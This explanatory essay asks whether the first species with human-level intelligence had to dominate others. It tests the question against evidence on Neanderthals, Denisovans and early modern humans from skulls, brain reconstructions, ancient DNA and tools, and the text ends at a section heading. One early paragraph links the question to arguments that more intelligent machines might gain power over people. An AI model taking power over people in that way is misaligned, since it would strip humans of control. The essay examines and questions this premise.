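# Did the First Species with Human-Level Intelligence Have to Dominate? The Evidence from Neanderthals and Early Modern Humans

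## The claim, its parts, and the species involved

*Homo sapiens* is the only living hominin. Hominins are all the species on the human side of the split from chimpanzees. Older texts and much writing about AI call them "hominids", a term that now also includes the great apes. For most of its history, *Homo sapiens* lived alongside other hominins. About 100,000 years ago, Neanderthals lived in Europe and western Asia, their relatives the Denisovans lived across eastern Asia, and *Homo floresiensis*, a species little more than a metre tall, lived on an Indonesian island. All of them had disappeared as separate populations by about 40,000 years ago, or not long after.

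A common claim is that the first species to reach human-level intelligence came to dominate all the others, and did so because it was more intelligent. Arguments about artificial intelligence rest on this claim. If greater intelligence gave one species power over the rest, machines more intelligent than people might gain power over people. The philosopher Nick Bostrom opens *Superintelligence* (2014), his book on that danger, with a version of the claim.

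"Human-level intelligence" here means that an individual's ability to learn, reason, plan and communicate falls within the range found in living people. A forager and a nuclear engineer are both within that range, since they differ mostly in what they have learned.

### Four claims in one

The explanation packs together four claims:

1. One species reached human-level intelligence before any other.
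2. That same species prevailed.
3. It prevailed because of its intelligence.
4. It had to prevail.

Each of these can be false without making all the others false. Suppose Neanderthals and early modern humans (the *Homo sapiens* of the Stone Age) both inherited human-level intelligence from a common ancestor. Then neither species came first, although one still outlasted the other. If Neanderthals instead reached that level earlier and disappeared anyway, there was a first species, but the other one outlasted it.

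The causal claim needs evidence of its own, because early modern humans may have outlasted the other species through larger numbers, wider trade or better luck. It would also be circular to infer from the Neanderthals' disappearance that they were less intelligent, and then to explain the disappearance by their lower intelligence. Avoiding this requires a measure of intelligence, or of something close to it, that doesn't depend on which species survived.

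Necessity is even harder to establish, because history happened only once. An outcome can also be nearly inevitable for reasons other than intelligence. A population ten times the size of its neighbour, for example, may absorb it nearly every time the two meet, even if individuals on both sides are equally clever.

### Two senses of dominance

"Dominate" can mean that a population replaces its close relatives or that it controls the fate of other species, and either can happen without the other. Grey squirrels have replaced red squirrels over most of England without governing them. People control cattle very thoroughly, yet cattle still number more than a billion.

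According to one argument, people can now decide whether gorillas survive because humans are more intelligent than gorillas, so greater intelligence must also explain why *Homo sapiens* came to dominate the Neanderthals.

The claim uses "dominate" in two senses. Modern humans replaced Neanderthals, a rival that hunted the same game, whereas they hold power over gorillas, which live in distant forests. Researchers can also test the intelligence gap between people and gorillas on living animals, but they cannot do this for Neanderthals. When the last Neanderthals disappeared, every human was a hunter-gatherer, and none could have decided what became of the gorillas. That power came tens of thousands of years later, with farming, firearms and states. If the people of 40,000 years ago already had human-level intelligence, intelligence alone did not give them the control that humans now have over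 gorillas.

### The species

Cro-Magnons were *Homo sapiens*, though popular accounts often contrast them with Neanderthals as if they were another extinct species. In 1868, road workers found human remains, flint tools and animal bones in the Cro-Magnon rock shelter at Les Eyzies, in south-western France. The shelter's name came to be used for the Stone Age *Homo sapiens* of Europe in general. Most researchers now write "early modern humans", which also includes members of the species in Africa and Asia.

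Neanderthals take their name from the Neander Valley in Germany, where quarry workers found a skeleton in 1856. They had long, low skulls with heavy brows, and their brains were at least as large as those of living people. They lived in Europe and western Asia from at least 430,000 until around 40,000 years ago, according to *Genetic diversity of late Neanderthals in northwestern Europe* (Bossoms Mesa, Essel and colleagues, 2026).

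Geneticists discovered the Denisovans in 2010, when DNA in a finger bone from Denisova Cave, in Siberia, revealed a previously undescribed population. For years afterwards, researchers had its genome but knew almost nothing about its anatomy. That has changed quickly with the identification of a nearly complete skull from Harbin, in north-eastern China, which researchers had struggled to classify by shape. In 2025 one team recovered Denisovan DNA from 0.3 milligrams of hardened plaque on the skull's only surviving molar, and another found Denisovan variants among proteins from the bone near the inner ear, according to El Cronista's *Scientists identify 146,000-year-old ‘Dragon Man’ skull as Denisovan*.

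In October 2026, Chinese researchers used proteins to identify the fossils from Xujiayao, a site 199,000 to 138,000 years old, as Denisovan. They used the fossils to compile a list of shared features, including a low braincase and thick skull bones. Xinhua's *Across China* (2026) reports that they also concluded that other puzzling East Asian fossils probably belong to the same population. That conclusion is based on shape, which can mislead. Mishol, Herzlinger and colleagues (2025), in *Candidate Denisovan fossils identified through gene regulatory phenotyping*, predicted Denisovan anatomy from DNA and looked for the skulls that fitted best. The three best matches included Harbin, which agrees with the molecular evidence, and Kabwe 1, which comes from Zambia, far from any confirmed Denisovan. Du (2026), in *Chinese scientists confirm Xujiayao hominins as Denisovans, revealing shared physical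 traits*, gives the whole population a span of about 300,000 to 45,000 years ago, possibly later, and a range from north-eastern Asia and the Tibetan plateau into parts of Southeast Asia.

*Homo erectus* is much older than any of these. It spread from Africa across Asia as far as Java, and many researchers think that it or a close relative was an ancestor of the later large-brained humans.

The two small-brained species are hard to fit into a simple story of rising intelligence. *Homo floresiensis* had a brain of only 380–430 ml. *Homo floresiensis Contextualized* describes the dispute that followed its discovery. Some researchers thought it descended from *Homo erectus* and had shrunk on its island, or that it came from a still more primitive hominin. Others thought it was a modern human with a growth disorder such as microcephaly. The disease theory now looks very hard to defend. *Early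 evolution of small body size in Homo floresiensis* (Kaifu, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) describes an upper-arm bone from Flores that is about 700,000 years old, before modern humans existed. Its microscopic structure shows that it belonged to an adult, yet it is 9–16% shorter and thinner than that of the original skeleton. One of the teeth reported in the paper resembles those of early *Homo erectus* from Java, which favours the shrinking theory, though some family-tree analyses still point to a more primitive ancestor.

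*Homo naledi* was discovered in 2013 in a South African cave system. *Brain structure and function in Homo naledi* (Cofran, Hurst and Hawks, 2026) gives its brain volume as 465–610 ml, within the range of the australopiths, hominins that lived more than a million years before it.

| Population | When (years ago) | Where | Brain volume (ml) |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Homo erectus* | about 1.9 million to 110,000 | Africa, Asia | roughly 550–1,250 |
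| *Homo floresiensis* | 100,000–60,000; its lineage from about 700,000 | Flores, Indonesia | 380–430 |
| Neanderthals | at least 430,000 to about 40,000 | Europe, western and central Asia | averages of 1,640 (men) and 1,460 (women) |
| *Homo naledi* | 335,000–241,000 | South Africa | 465–610 |
| Denisovans | about 300,000 to 45,000, possibly later | Siberia, East Asia, parts of Southeast Asia | about 1,420 (Harbin skull) |
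| Early modern humans | from about 300,000 | Africa, later Eurasia and Australia | about 1,350 on average in living people; somewhat more in Stone Age Europeans |

The figures for *Homo erectus* and early modern humans are rounded textbook values, and the Denisovan figure comes from one skull. The figures still vary widely between species. The lineage on Flores lasted for more than 600,000 years, about twice as long as *Homo sapiens* has existed, and its last members had brains about a third the size of ours.

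### What bones, tools and DNA can show

Researchers scan or fill the hollow of a skull to make an endocast, a model of the inside of the braincase that shows the brain's outline. Its volume in millilitres almost equals the brain's mass in grams, so brain size is fairly easy to estimate even from damaged fossils. The skull that Cofran and colleagues studied lacked its base and part of its back. They reconstructed the missing parts fifteen times, each time using a different reference, from single fossils to the average living human. The fifteen results differed from one another less than almost any two living people do. An endocast also keeps faint traces of the brain's surface folds, but not its wiring or what the individual knew.

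Stone tools survive where wood, hide and string rot. They are evidence of performance, meaning what people did. Capacity, meaning what those people could have learned to do, may have been much greater, since somebody who has never seen a bow can learn to use one. Archaeologists divide this part of the Eurasian Stone Age into the Middle Palaeolithic and the Upper Palaeolithic. A tool's style is not necessarily a reliable guide to its maker's species, even though the transition between these periods in Europe roughly coincides with the Neanderthals' disappearance.

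Tools are seldom found next to the bones of whoever made them, and even when they are, the link between them may be poor. Belgium's Meuse Basin is unusually rich in Neanderthal sites, but most were excavated in the nineteenth century, and Bossoms Mesa and colleagues note that the bones are now hard to match to particular sets of tools. Better-documented finds are slowly arriving. In *Newfound fossils are spilling Denisovan secrets*, Kreier (2026) reports Denisovan teeth and bone fragments from a Chinese cave that also held stone tools and animal bones.

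Ancient DNA can identify people from tiny pieces of bone, or from sediment alone. In *A high-coverage Neandertal genome from the Altai Mountains*, Massilani, Peyrégne and colleagues (2026) used 14.1 milligrams of bone powder to sequence the complete genome of a Neanderthal man who lived about 110,000 years ago. The powder came from a splinter with no recognisable shape, which they had identified as hominin from its proteins. *Pleistocene chronology and history of hominins and fauna at Denisova Cave* reports hominin DNA in 56 of 437 sediment samples from one chamber. But DNA decays, faster in warm places, and people who handle fossils leave their own DNA on them. Modern contamination ranged from 0.4% to 90.3% in the material that Bossoms Mesa and colleagues tested, so they kept only the fragments with the chemical damage that comes with age.

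A genome also carries information about the size of the population it came from, expressed as an effective population size. This is the size of an idealised population that would lose genetic diversity as fast as the real one. In the idealised population, everyone has the same chance of leaving offspring, and chance alone removes a fraction 1/(2*N*) of the remaining diversity each generation, where *N* is the number of individuals. That is 0.05% for 1,000 individuals and 0.005% for 10,000. Real populations usually lose diversity faster than an idealised population of the same size, because some people have many children and others none, and because the effects of a population crash last long after numbers recover. A population with an effective size of 3,000 could therefore have had many more than 3,000 people.

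By this measure Neanderthals were few. *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution* cites estimates of a few thousand for Neanderthals, and lower estimates of 5,000 to 30,000 for *Homo sapiens* in Eurasia. Some estimates for *Homo sapiens* are far higher. The difference is also visible within individuals. In the Neanderthal that Massilani and colleagues sequenced, the two copies of the genome inherited from its parents differed at about 1.2 positions in every 10,000, compared with 6 to 8 in early modern humans.

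### Neanderthal DNA in living people

Admixture is interbreeding that leaves one population's DNA in another. For a while geneticists thought Neanderthals had left no DNA in modern humans. They could read only Neanderthals' mitochondrial DNA, a short stretch that passes from mother to child, and no living person carries the Neanderthal version. *A question of scale* explains that this was weak evidence because chance can easily wipe out a single maternal line. In 2010, the first Neanderthal genome from the cell nucleus reversed the conclusion.

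The test behind that reversal is simple enough to describe. *Inferring archaic introgression from hominin genetic data* gives its history and its name, the ABBA-BABA test. Line up the genomes of an African, a non-African, a Neanderthal and a chimpanzee. Keep the positions where the Neanderthal has a newer variant that the chimpanzee lacks, and where exactly one of the two living people shares it. If their ancestors never interbred with Neanderthals, each person should share the variant about equally often. Call the two counts *n* (non-African) and *a* (African). The statistic is

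D = (*n* − *a*) / (*n* + *a*)

and it should come out near zero. It came out positive: non-Africans matched the Neanderthal too often. The 2010 estimate was that 1–4% of their DNA came from Neanderthals.

Later work has narrowed this to 2–3% for all non-Africans (Iasi, Ringbauer and Peter, 2021, *An Extended Admixture Pulse Model Reveals the Limitations to Human–Neandertal Introgression Dating*). People of wholly African descent carry much less Neanderthal DNA. *Earliest modern human genomes constrain timing of Neanderthal admixture* reports 2.9% in some of the oldest *Homo sapiens* genomes from Europe, from Ranis in Germany and Zlatý kůň in Czechia. Their Neanderthal segments are longer than those in later hunter-gatherers, as expected, because each generation reshuffles the genome and shortens inherited segments.

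The original share of Neanderthal ancestry was probably higher than today's. *Outstanding questions in the study of archaic hominin admixture* reports that Neanderthal ancestry is 1.54 times the average in the fifth of the genome with the fewest important elements, where selection should be weakest. If selection did not affect that part, today's average of 2% implies an original share of just over 3%. The same review estimates that Melanesians also have 2–5% Denisovan ancestry.

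All this makes "species" a loose word. The textbook definition is a group whose members can breed with one another and have fertile offspring. Neanderthals and early modern humans did so, and some researchers therefore classify both as *Homo sapiens*. Others keep them apart because their skeletons differ clearly and there are hints that some hybrids were less fertile. Liang and Nielsen (2011), in *Q&A*, answer yes to the question of whether modern humans have Neanderthal ancestors. Separate names are still convenient, but they do not show that the two populations were as separate as people and gorillas are.

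Neanderthals are also extinct only in some senses. No Neanderthal population or way of life has existed for about 40,000 years, but Neanderthal DNA makes up 2% of the genomes of some 6.5 billion people. That is as much DNA as in about 130 million complete Neanderthal genomes, far more than there can have been at any time when Neanderthals were alive. Some early modern humans in Europe, including the Ranis people, left little or no genetic trace in anyone living today, so they fared worse genetically than the Neanderthals even though their species prevailed.

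So "prevailed" can only mean that one population survived as a distinct population and the other did not. If the two were a single species, the claim about the *first species* to reach human-level intelligence cannot be about Neanderthals and early modern humans, because both would belong to the winning species.

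## What skulls, brains and genes say about relative intelligence

Whether Neanderthals and early modern humans were one species or two, one population may have been more intelligent on average. Anatomists have looked for such a difference in skulls since they began studying Neanderthals. In 1857, Hermann Schaaffhausen examined the skull from the Neander Valley and placed it at a "low stage of development", according to ScienceAlert's *Brain scans reveal a surprise about Neanderthal intelligence*. He had only one specimen and was working two years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*.

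Brain size doesn't support Schaaffhausen, because Neanderthal brains were slightly larger than modern ones on average. But this doesn't show that Neanderthals were more intelligent, because they had heavier bodies, and larger animals usually have larger brains. An elephant's brain, for example, is about three times the size of a person's. Much of any brain also deals with movement and the senses, and two brains of equal volume can divide the space differently. They can also differ in how many neurons (nerve cells) they contain and how those neurons connect. Piszczek, Kaczanowska and Haubensak (2023), in *Towards correlative archaeology of the human mind*, conclude from the similar sizes that a large brain alone cannot be what makes living people special. Researchers therefore now debate the sizes of particular brain regions, although nobody has ever seen these regions in a Neanderthal.

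### Fitting a brain into a fossil skull

Brain regions are difficult to identify from the faint traces of folds on an endocast, and specialists disagree about the results. *Reconstructing the Neanderthal brain using computational anatomy* (Kochiyama et al., 2018) uses a method that doesn't depend on those traces.

The researchers began with MRI scans of 1,185 living people. Software separated each scan into grey matter (mostly the bodies of neurons), white matter (mostly the fibres that connect them) and the surrounding fluid, and averaged the results into a standard brain inside a standard endocast. It then calculated how to stretch and squeeze each fossil endocast to match the standard one. Reversing this change reshapes the standard brain, with its labelled regions, to fit inside the fossil skull, so the researchers can measure each region.

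Specialists call this deformation mapping. Its main weakness is that the fossil provides only the brain's outline. Kochiyama and colleagues took the boundaries between brain regions from living people, assuming that modern brain maps were the best available stand-in for the brain of the two populations' common ancestor. If Neanderthals had a larger visual region and a smaller region next to it, but the inside of the skull there had the same shape as in modern humans, the reconstruction would miss the difference.

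Researchers can check part of the procedure on living people. *From fossils to mind*, a 2023 review, describes a team that used MRI to reconstruct both the outer surface of the brain and the endocast, and found consistent left-right asymmetries in the two. This supports using endocasts to infer the brain's outline, but researchers have no such check for the inside of a Neanderthal brain.

### Eye sockets, round skulls and the cerebellum

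*New insights into differences in brain organization between Neanderthals and anatomically modern humans* (Pearce, Stringer and Dunbar, 2013) suggests that Neanderthals could maintain fewer social relationships than early modern humans because they had less brain tissue available for tasks such as keeping track of other people. Neanderthals had larger eye sockets, so they probably had larger eyes. Larger eyes tend to go with a larger visual cortex, the region at the back of the brain that processes signals from the eyes. Neanderthals' heavier bodies would also have needed more brain tissue for movement and touch. Since the two groups had brains of about the same total size, Neanderthals would have had less tissue left for everything else.

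Endocasts provide some independent support for the anatomical part of this argument. They suggest that Neanderthals had relatively large occipital lobes, the rearmost part of the brain, which contains the visual cortex. The inference from leftover brain volume to social ability is much weaker. A 2013 National Geographic article objected that the brain can produce the same behaviour in several ways, as studies of injured patients show, so a different layout need not mean a missing ability. The article also mentioned Franz Gall, the founder of phrenology, who inferred from the shape of women's heads that they were superstitious.

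Another argument concerns the shape of the whole braincase, which is round in living people but was long and low in Neanderthals. In *The evolution of modern human brain shape*, Neubauer, Hublin and Gunz (2018) compared *Homo sapiens* fossils of different ages and found that the round shape developed gradually. The oldest fossils, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. These early humans already had brains as large as those of living people, but their braincases were still long. The fully modern shape appeared only between about 100,000 and 35,000 years ago. Zimmer (2018) explains that skulls became rounder because certain brain regions changed size, above all the cerebellum, a densely folded structure under the back of the brain.

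The timing fits the idea that a late change in the brain gave early modern humans an advantage over Neanderthals. But it means that *Homo sapiens* lacked the round shape for about two-thirds of its existence. If the shape made people more intelligent, later *Homo sapiens* had that advantage over earlier *Homo sapiens* as well as over Neanderthals.

Gunz and another group of colleagues then looked for genes that affect the shape, and found two pieces of Neanderthal DNA, near the genes UBR4 and PHLPP1, that go with slightly less round braincases in living people. According to Lab Manager's *Neandertal Genes Give Clues to Human Brain Evolution*, carriers of the piece near UBR4 have slightly lower activity of that gene in the putamen, a structure that helps to prepare and learn movements. Carriers of the other piece have slightly higher PHLPP1 activity in the cerebellum, which should reduce the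 insulation around nerve fibres there. These effects are so small that they show up only in very large samples. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology's *Frequently asked questions* (2018) about the work, the team said it did not expect any straightforward correlation between brain shape and behaviour.

*Neanderthal-Derived Genetic Variation Shapes Modern Human Cranium and Brain* (2017) had already reported a similar pattern across the whole genome. Among healthy people of European descent, those with more Neanderthal variants had skulls slightly more like those of Neanderthals, particularly at the back and sides. Their brains also differed in the visual cortex and in a fold of the parietal lobe. So the genes that shaped Neanderthal heads still affect head shape in living people, but the researchers did not show that these genes affect how well anyone thinks.

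The more specific argument about the cerebellum comes from Kochiyama and colleagues, who compared four Neanderthals with four early modern humans. They expected a difference in the frontal lobes, which contribute to planning and self-control, but Scientific American reports that they found none. This agreed with older work on endocasts. Scientific American's *Reading Neandertal Minds* reports the anthropologist Ralph Holloway's view that the frontal lobes of the two populations were nearly identical. *A Brain for Speech*, a 2018 review, adds that both had relatively wide frontal lobes and a deeper hollow in the skull beside part of Broca's region, which is important for speech, though nobody knows what these features meant for ability.

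The Neanderthals did have smaller cerebellums, relative to the rest of the brain, than the early modern humans. The table below compares the four Neanderthals with the two early modern humans from Israel, Qafzeh 9 and Skhul 5. The cerebrum is the large, folded upper part of the brain. The last column shows the ratio of the two volumes.

| Fossil | Population | Cerebrum (ml) | Cerebellum (ml) | Cerebellum relative to cerebrum |
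|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amud 1 | Neanderthal | 1,304 | 182 | 14.0% |
| La Ferrassie 1 | Neanderthal | 1,268 | 166 | 13.1% |
| La Chapelle-aux-Saints 1 | Neanderthal | 1,159 | 140 | 12.1% |
| Forbes' Quarry 1 | Neanderthal | 912 | 106 | 11.6% |
| Skhul 5 | Early modern human | 1,053 | 146 | 13.9% |
| Qafzeh 9 | Early modern human | 1,075 | 147 | 13.7% |

The Neanderthals average 12.7% and the two early modern humans 13.8%. But Amud 1, a Neanderthal who also lived in what is now Israel, has the highest figure of the six. Samples this small are also very sensitive to chance. Even if two populations were identical, the averages of four random individuals from each would typically differ by about 0.7 standard deviations. (Standard deviation measures spread. In a bell-shaped distribution, about two-thirds of people fall within one standard deviation of the average.) The true difference could therefore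 be much smaller or much larger than the measured one.

Kochiyama and colleagues related cerebellum size to ability using the Human Connectome Project, a database of brain scans and test results from the same living people. People with larger cerebellums tended to do better on tests of attention, language processing, memory and cognitive flexibility (the ability to switch between tasks or rules). The researchers inferred that early modern humans may have had an advantage in these abilities. Robin Dunbar, who had himself argued from eye sockets that Neanderthals were at a social disadvantage, was critical. He told Scientific American that the cerebellum mostly coordinates other brain regions and is not itself responsible for so many higher functions.

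### Neanderthal differences beside modern ones

All these arguments are about the possible effects of a measured difference between Neanderthals and early modern humans. Schoenemann, Holloway and colleagues (2026), in *Neanderthal brain and cognition reconsidered*, asked whether the differences were unusually large. Average brain anatomy also differs between living populations, and earlier researchers had not compared those differences with the Neanderthal ones.

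The team applied deformation mapping to MRI scans of Americans of European descent and ethnic Han Chinese people. Each group had 100 people according to Live Science's *Neanderthals' brains weren't to blame for their demise, new study suggests*, but 200 according to GB News' *Cavemen who died 40,000 years ago were just as smart as humans*. For each of 13 brain regions, the researchers compared the difference between the American and Chinese averages with the difference that earlier work had reported between Neanderthals and the early modern humans of their time. The difference between the two living groups was larger in 9 of the 13 regions.

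They conclude that anyone who considers the Neanderthal differences important for intelligence and evolution must say the same about the differences between Americans and Chinese people. Nearly all researchers reject the claim about living people, so by this argument they have no reason to accept the one about Neanderthals on this evidence. This is a good reply to the older argument, which inferred a limited mind directly from an unusual skull, but it doesn't show how intelligent Neanderthals were. It also assumes that equal differences in volume are equally important, whether they are between two living populations or between lineages that had been separate for hundreds of thousands of years.

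In the other four regions, the Neanderthal gap was at least as large as the gap between the living groups. According to Live Science, one of the largest Neanderthal differences was in anatomy that correlates with attention and inhibition, which might mean Neanderthals had slightly weaker self-control. Schoenemann answered that the correlations between brain anatomy and cognition are very weak.

When brain anatomy correlates only weakly with ability, even a large anatomical difference predicts a small difference in ability. If a brain region is on average one standard deviation smaller in one group than in another, and the correlation between its size and a test score is 0.1, the predicted difference in average score is 0.1 standard deviations. Schoenemann and colleagues calculated that the differences between Neanderthal and early modern human endocasts predict differences in cognition of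 0.14 standard deviations or less.

### How small is 0.14 standard deviations?

Take two groups whose scores follow bell curves of the same width. Measure scores in standard deviations, and set the lower group's average at 0 and the higher group's at 0.14. The curves cross halfway between the averages, at 0.07. If Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*, the area the two curves have in common is

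2 × Φ(−0.07) = 2 × 0.472 = 0.944

so the distributions overlap by about 94%.

Now pick one person at random from each group. The difference between their scores averages 0.14, with a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, because both scores vary. The chance that the person from the higher group scores better is

Φ(0.14 / 1.41) = Φ(0.099) = 0.54

or 54%, against 50% if the groups were identical. On the scale of a modern IQ test, where one standard deviation is 15 points, the gap would be about 2 points. Anyone who met a few dozen members of both groups would be very unlikely to notice it. Smithsonian Magazine's *Did Homo Sapiens Really Outsmart Neanderthals?* quotes Schoenemann's own view that any average difference would have been "very subtle, if detectable at all".

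A small gap between two groups' averages has a larger effect at the extremes. In the lower group, 2.3% of people would score more than two standard deviations above that group's average, while 3.1% of the higher group would pass the same mark. The higher group would then have about 1.4 times as many exceptionally able people per head, which would matter if such people made most of the inventions. But the lower group would have just as many in total if its population were about 40% larger.

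### Could a small difference still have mattered?

Naomichi Ogihara, who worked on the 2018 cerebellum study with Kochiyama, agrees that interbreeding with a much larger population helped make Neanderthals disappear. But he told Cottier (2026), in *Neanderthals may have been just as smart as modern human peers*, that a full explanation must also include a gap in intelligence, because even a small average difference could matter over many generations.

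Schoenemann and colleagues, however, doubted that such a slight advantage could have contributed much to the replacement, because it happened so quickly. *Neanderthals Didn't Go Extinct Because Of Their Intelligence* (Taub, 2026) reports that the two populations overlapped in Europe for an estimated 2,600 to 5,400 years.

This range is about 100 to 200 generations. How much an advantage could change the populations' relative size in that time depends on how much it affects births and deaths. If one population grows 2% more per generation than the other, its relative size increases sevenfold in 100 generations and more than fiftyfold in 200. If it grows only 0.1% more, its relative size increases by about a fifth in 200 generations. Nobody knows how many extra surviving children, if any, a hunter-gatherer population would have gained from scoring 0.14 standard deviations higher. Ogihara's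 point is therefore possible despite the short overlap, but no evidence supports it yet.

The figure of 0.14 is also uncertain because it rests on a few fossil skulls and on a method that Schoenemann considers far from perfect, though possibly the best available unless somebody finds a preserved Neanderthal brain. The modern comparison covers only two living populations. The researchers point out that other pairs might differ more, which would make the Neanderthals look even less unusual.

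More fundamentally, the prediction covers only abilities that correlate with the size of brain regions. A skull preserves no trace of how densely neurons were packed, how they were connected, the chemistry of their signals, or temperament. A population whose members were more curious, more patient or more willing to trust strangers might behave very differently from its neighbours without scoring higher on any test of reasoning. The correlations between volume and ability also come from living people, so they may not apply to a brain with different wiring.

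### Genes in the laboratory: TKTL1 and NOVA1

DNA might provide evidence about Neanderthal brains that skulls can't. Geneticists can compare Neanderthal genomes with those of living people and list the places where nearly everyone alive has a newer variant that Neanderthals lacked. They can then test what a change does by adding the modern version of the gene to an animal, or by editing the older version into human stem cells and growing an organoid, a tiny ball of tissue that develops somewhat like part of an embryo's brain.

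TKTL1 has produced the most striking results. The modern and archaic versions of its protein differ by a single amino acid out of hundreds. In experiments described by Piszczek and colleagues, adding the modern version to developing mouse and ferret brains led to many more neurons in the frontal part of the cortex, and removing its function in human organoids had the opposite effect. The modern version leads to more neurons because it increases the number of progenitors, the dividing cells that give rise to them. If the same thing happens in people, modern humans have more frontal neurons than Neanderthals had, in a cortex of similar size, and an endocast would not show the difference.

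The NOVA1 gene influences how neurons form connections. In 2021 a team at the University of California, San Diego, edited the archaic version into human cells and grew organoids from them. Rambler's *В США вырастили мини-мозги неандертальца* reports that the activity of 277 genes changed. Compared with organoids carrying the modern version, these had uneven surfaces, matured earlier, stayed smaller and had neurons that became active sooner. The researchers speculated that Neanderthal brains were better connected for vision and spatial tasks than for social contact, and that a lack of social networks may have led to the Neanderthals' extinction.

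That last step goes far beyond the experiment. An organoid has no eyes, body or companions, so it cannot show how social Neanderthals were. The researchers reasoned partly that there must have been a reason why carriers of the old version died out while carriers of the new one spread. This assumes that the gene contributed to the outcome, which is what they needed to show. Goldfield also cautions in *The Neanderthal Brain* that such work cannot yet show how Neanderthal brains functioned. An edited organoid is human tissue with one archaic change, so it lacks the thousands of other differences that evolved together in Neanderthals.

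In *Many people have a little Neandertal in the brain. Does it matter?*, Hawks explains why single genes came to seem so important. Early researchers could scan only a few dozen people at a time and so could detect only very large effects. This led them to concentrate on genes in which a mutation was already known to have catastrophic results. But a gene that ruins an ability when it breaks may not explain why one healthy population is better at it than another. Hawks thinks most Neanderthal genes work as simple replacements for the modern versions.

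Living people offer a more direct test. Barbara Molz and colleagues, in *Evaluating the effects of archaic protein-altering variants in living human adults* (2025), searched the DNA of more than 450,000 adult volunteers in UK Biobank, a British research database, for people who lacked protein changes that geneticists had believed to be universal in modern humans. For 17 of the 37 changes they could test, at least a few people had the archaic version instead.

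For one of these genes, SSH2, which has a role in brain cell development, the team compared the health, psychiatric and cognitive traits of 19 unrelated carriers with those of other people and found no obvious effect. The researchers then turned to TKTL1. Technology Networks' *What Rare Neanderthal DNA in Living People Reveals About Us* presents the TKTL1 work as a warning that large effects in the laboratory may not match what happens in people.

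These results count against the idea that any one of these changes is essential to a modern mind, because a few people manage without it. They are weak evidence about small effects, because with only 19 carriers, chance alone would typically shift the group's average score by about 0.23 standard deviations, more than the difference Schoenemann and colleagues predicted from skulls. People who volunteer for such databases also tend to be healthier than average, so anyone seriously harmed by an archaic variant might never have joined. Several changes could also have a large combined effect even if each does little on its own.

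Some researchers have therefore looked at many genes at once. Piszczek and colleagues describe a computational study that combined archaic genomes, maps of where genes are active in the brain, and scans of living people performing mental tasks. It found that natural selection had affected language and strategic thinking more than other abilities in the modern human line after it split from Neanderthals and Denisovans. This is probably the best genetic evidence for a cognitive difference, but it is indirect. The researchers inferred a gene's role from the brain regions where it is active, and one gene can have many roles. Signs of selection also do not show how much an ability changed, or whether Neanderthals improved in the same way through different genes.

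### An inherited variant that changes the brain

In November 2026 Hugo Zeberg and Svante Pääbo, geneticists at the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology, reported an unusually strong effect of Neanderthal DNA on the brains of living people. The variant is a four-letter deletion in the DNA of chromosome 14, near DAAM1, a gene with a role in brain development. They found it in all five Neanderthal genomes they examined and in neither of two Denisovan genomes. Among living people, it occurs only in those with ancestry from outside Africa. The deletion sits in a stretch of DNA 59,700 letters long that these people share with Neanderthals. GeekWeek's *Genetycy odkryli coś dziwnego w naszym DNA. Mamy to po neandertalczykach* (2026) explains that a stretch this long would not have survived intact since the common ancestor of Neanderthals and modern humans, so modern humans must have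 acquired it later, through interbreeding. According to Hashemi's *A Gene Variant Inherited From Neanderthals Might Affect Modern Humans' Brain Size* (2026), about 20% of people with European ancestry have at least one copy of the variant.

Each copy is associated with an occipital lobe about 0.85 ml smaller on average, or about 1.7 ml smaller in people with two copies. The largest reduction is in the cuneus, a part of the visual cortex. This is surprising because Neanderthals seem to have had relatively large occipital lobes. But hundreds or thousands of genes influence the size of a brain region, and Neanderthals could have had other variants that enlarged this one. The geneticist Tony Capra made a similar point in Live Science's *Neanderthal genes linked to lower risk of schizophrenia in modern humans*, saying that one variant does not represent everything that shaped Neanderthal brains.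 *Effects of introgressed Neanderthal alleles on present-day brain morphology*, an April 2026 preprint from a separate team, examined 370 brain measurements from nearly 40,000 people. It also found a strong effect near DAAM1, with opposite effects on the cuneus and the neighbouring precuneus.

Zeberg and Pääbo then looked for effects on the mind and found that people with two copies of the variant had nearly 10% lower odds of schizophrenia. They found no general tendency for Neanderthal DNA to reduce that risk, according to Infobae's *Identifican una variante heredada de los neandertales que podría vincularse con un cambio cerebral* (2026). El Espectador's *El rastro de los neandertales que aún influye en el cerebro* reports that they also found no significant association between the variant and general intelligence or education. The researchers have not established which change in this stretch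 of DNA is responsible, or how it alters the brain.

The result is weak evidence against the eye-socket argument, which holds that a larger visual cortex leaves less room for other abilities. If that were so, we might expect people with a smaller visual cortex to do slightly better on intelligence tests, but carriers of this variant do not. The evidence is weak because the 1.7 ml difference is only about 0.1% of an average brain. Zeberg concludes that a Neanderthal variant can have a relatively strong effect on brain anatomy without affecting intelligence.

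Studies of inherited variants are also biased, because some 2,000 generations of natural selection have removed many of the more harmful pieces of Neanderthal DNA from living people. A Neanderthal variant that seriously reduced a mental ability that mattered for survival would probably have disappeared long ago, so these studies would miss it.

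## What tools, fire and art say about relative intelligence

Archaeologists look for evidence of intelligence in what Neanderthals made and did. These finds show the least that Neanderthals could do, but not the most. For example, a group that left no glue may have been able to make it but never needed any. The claim that Neanderthals were less intelligent is about the most they could do, so these finds alone can't establish it.

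A group's technology can fall far short of its members' abilities. Some recent hunter-gatherers did not know how to make fire, although they had ordinary human intelligence and could have learned. *Use it or lose it* (Arinyo i Prats, Sandgathe and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey of written accounts of 93 groups, five of which lacked this knowledge when ethnographers described them. The Onge of the Andaman Islands and the Yuquí of Bolivia collected natural fire, kept it burning, and borrowed a burning stick from a neighbour if it went out. The Sirionó, also of Bolivia, said they had once made fire by friction but had forgotten how.

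Early modern humans also make it hard to judge intelligence by tools, because for most of their history they made tools much like those of the Neanderthals. The early modern humans found at Skhul and Qafzeh, in Israel, used Middle Palaeolithic stone tools about 100,000 years ago. If such tools are a sign of limited intelligence, then *Homo sapiens* had limited intelligence too.

### Eleven explanations and a fairer comparison

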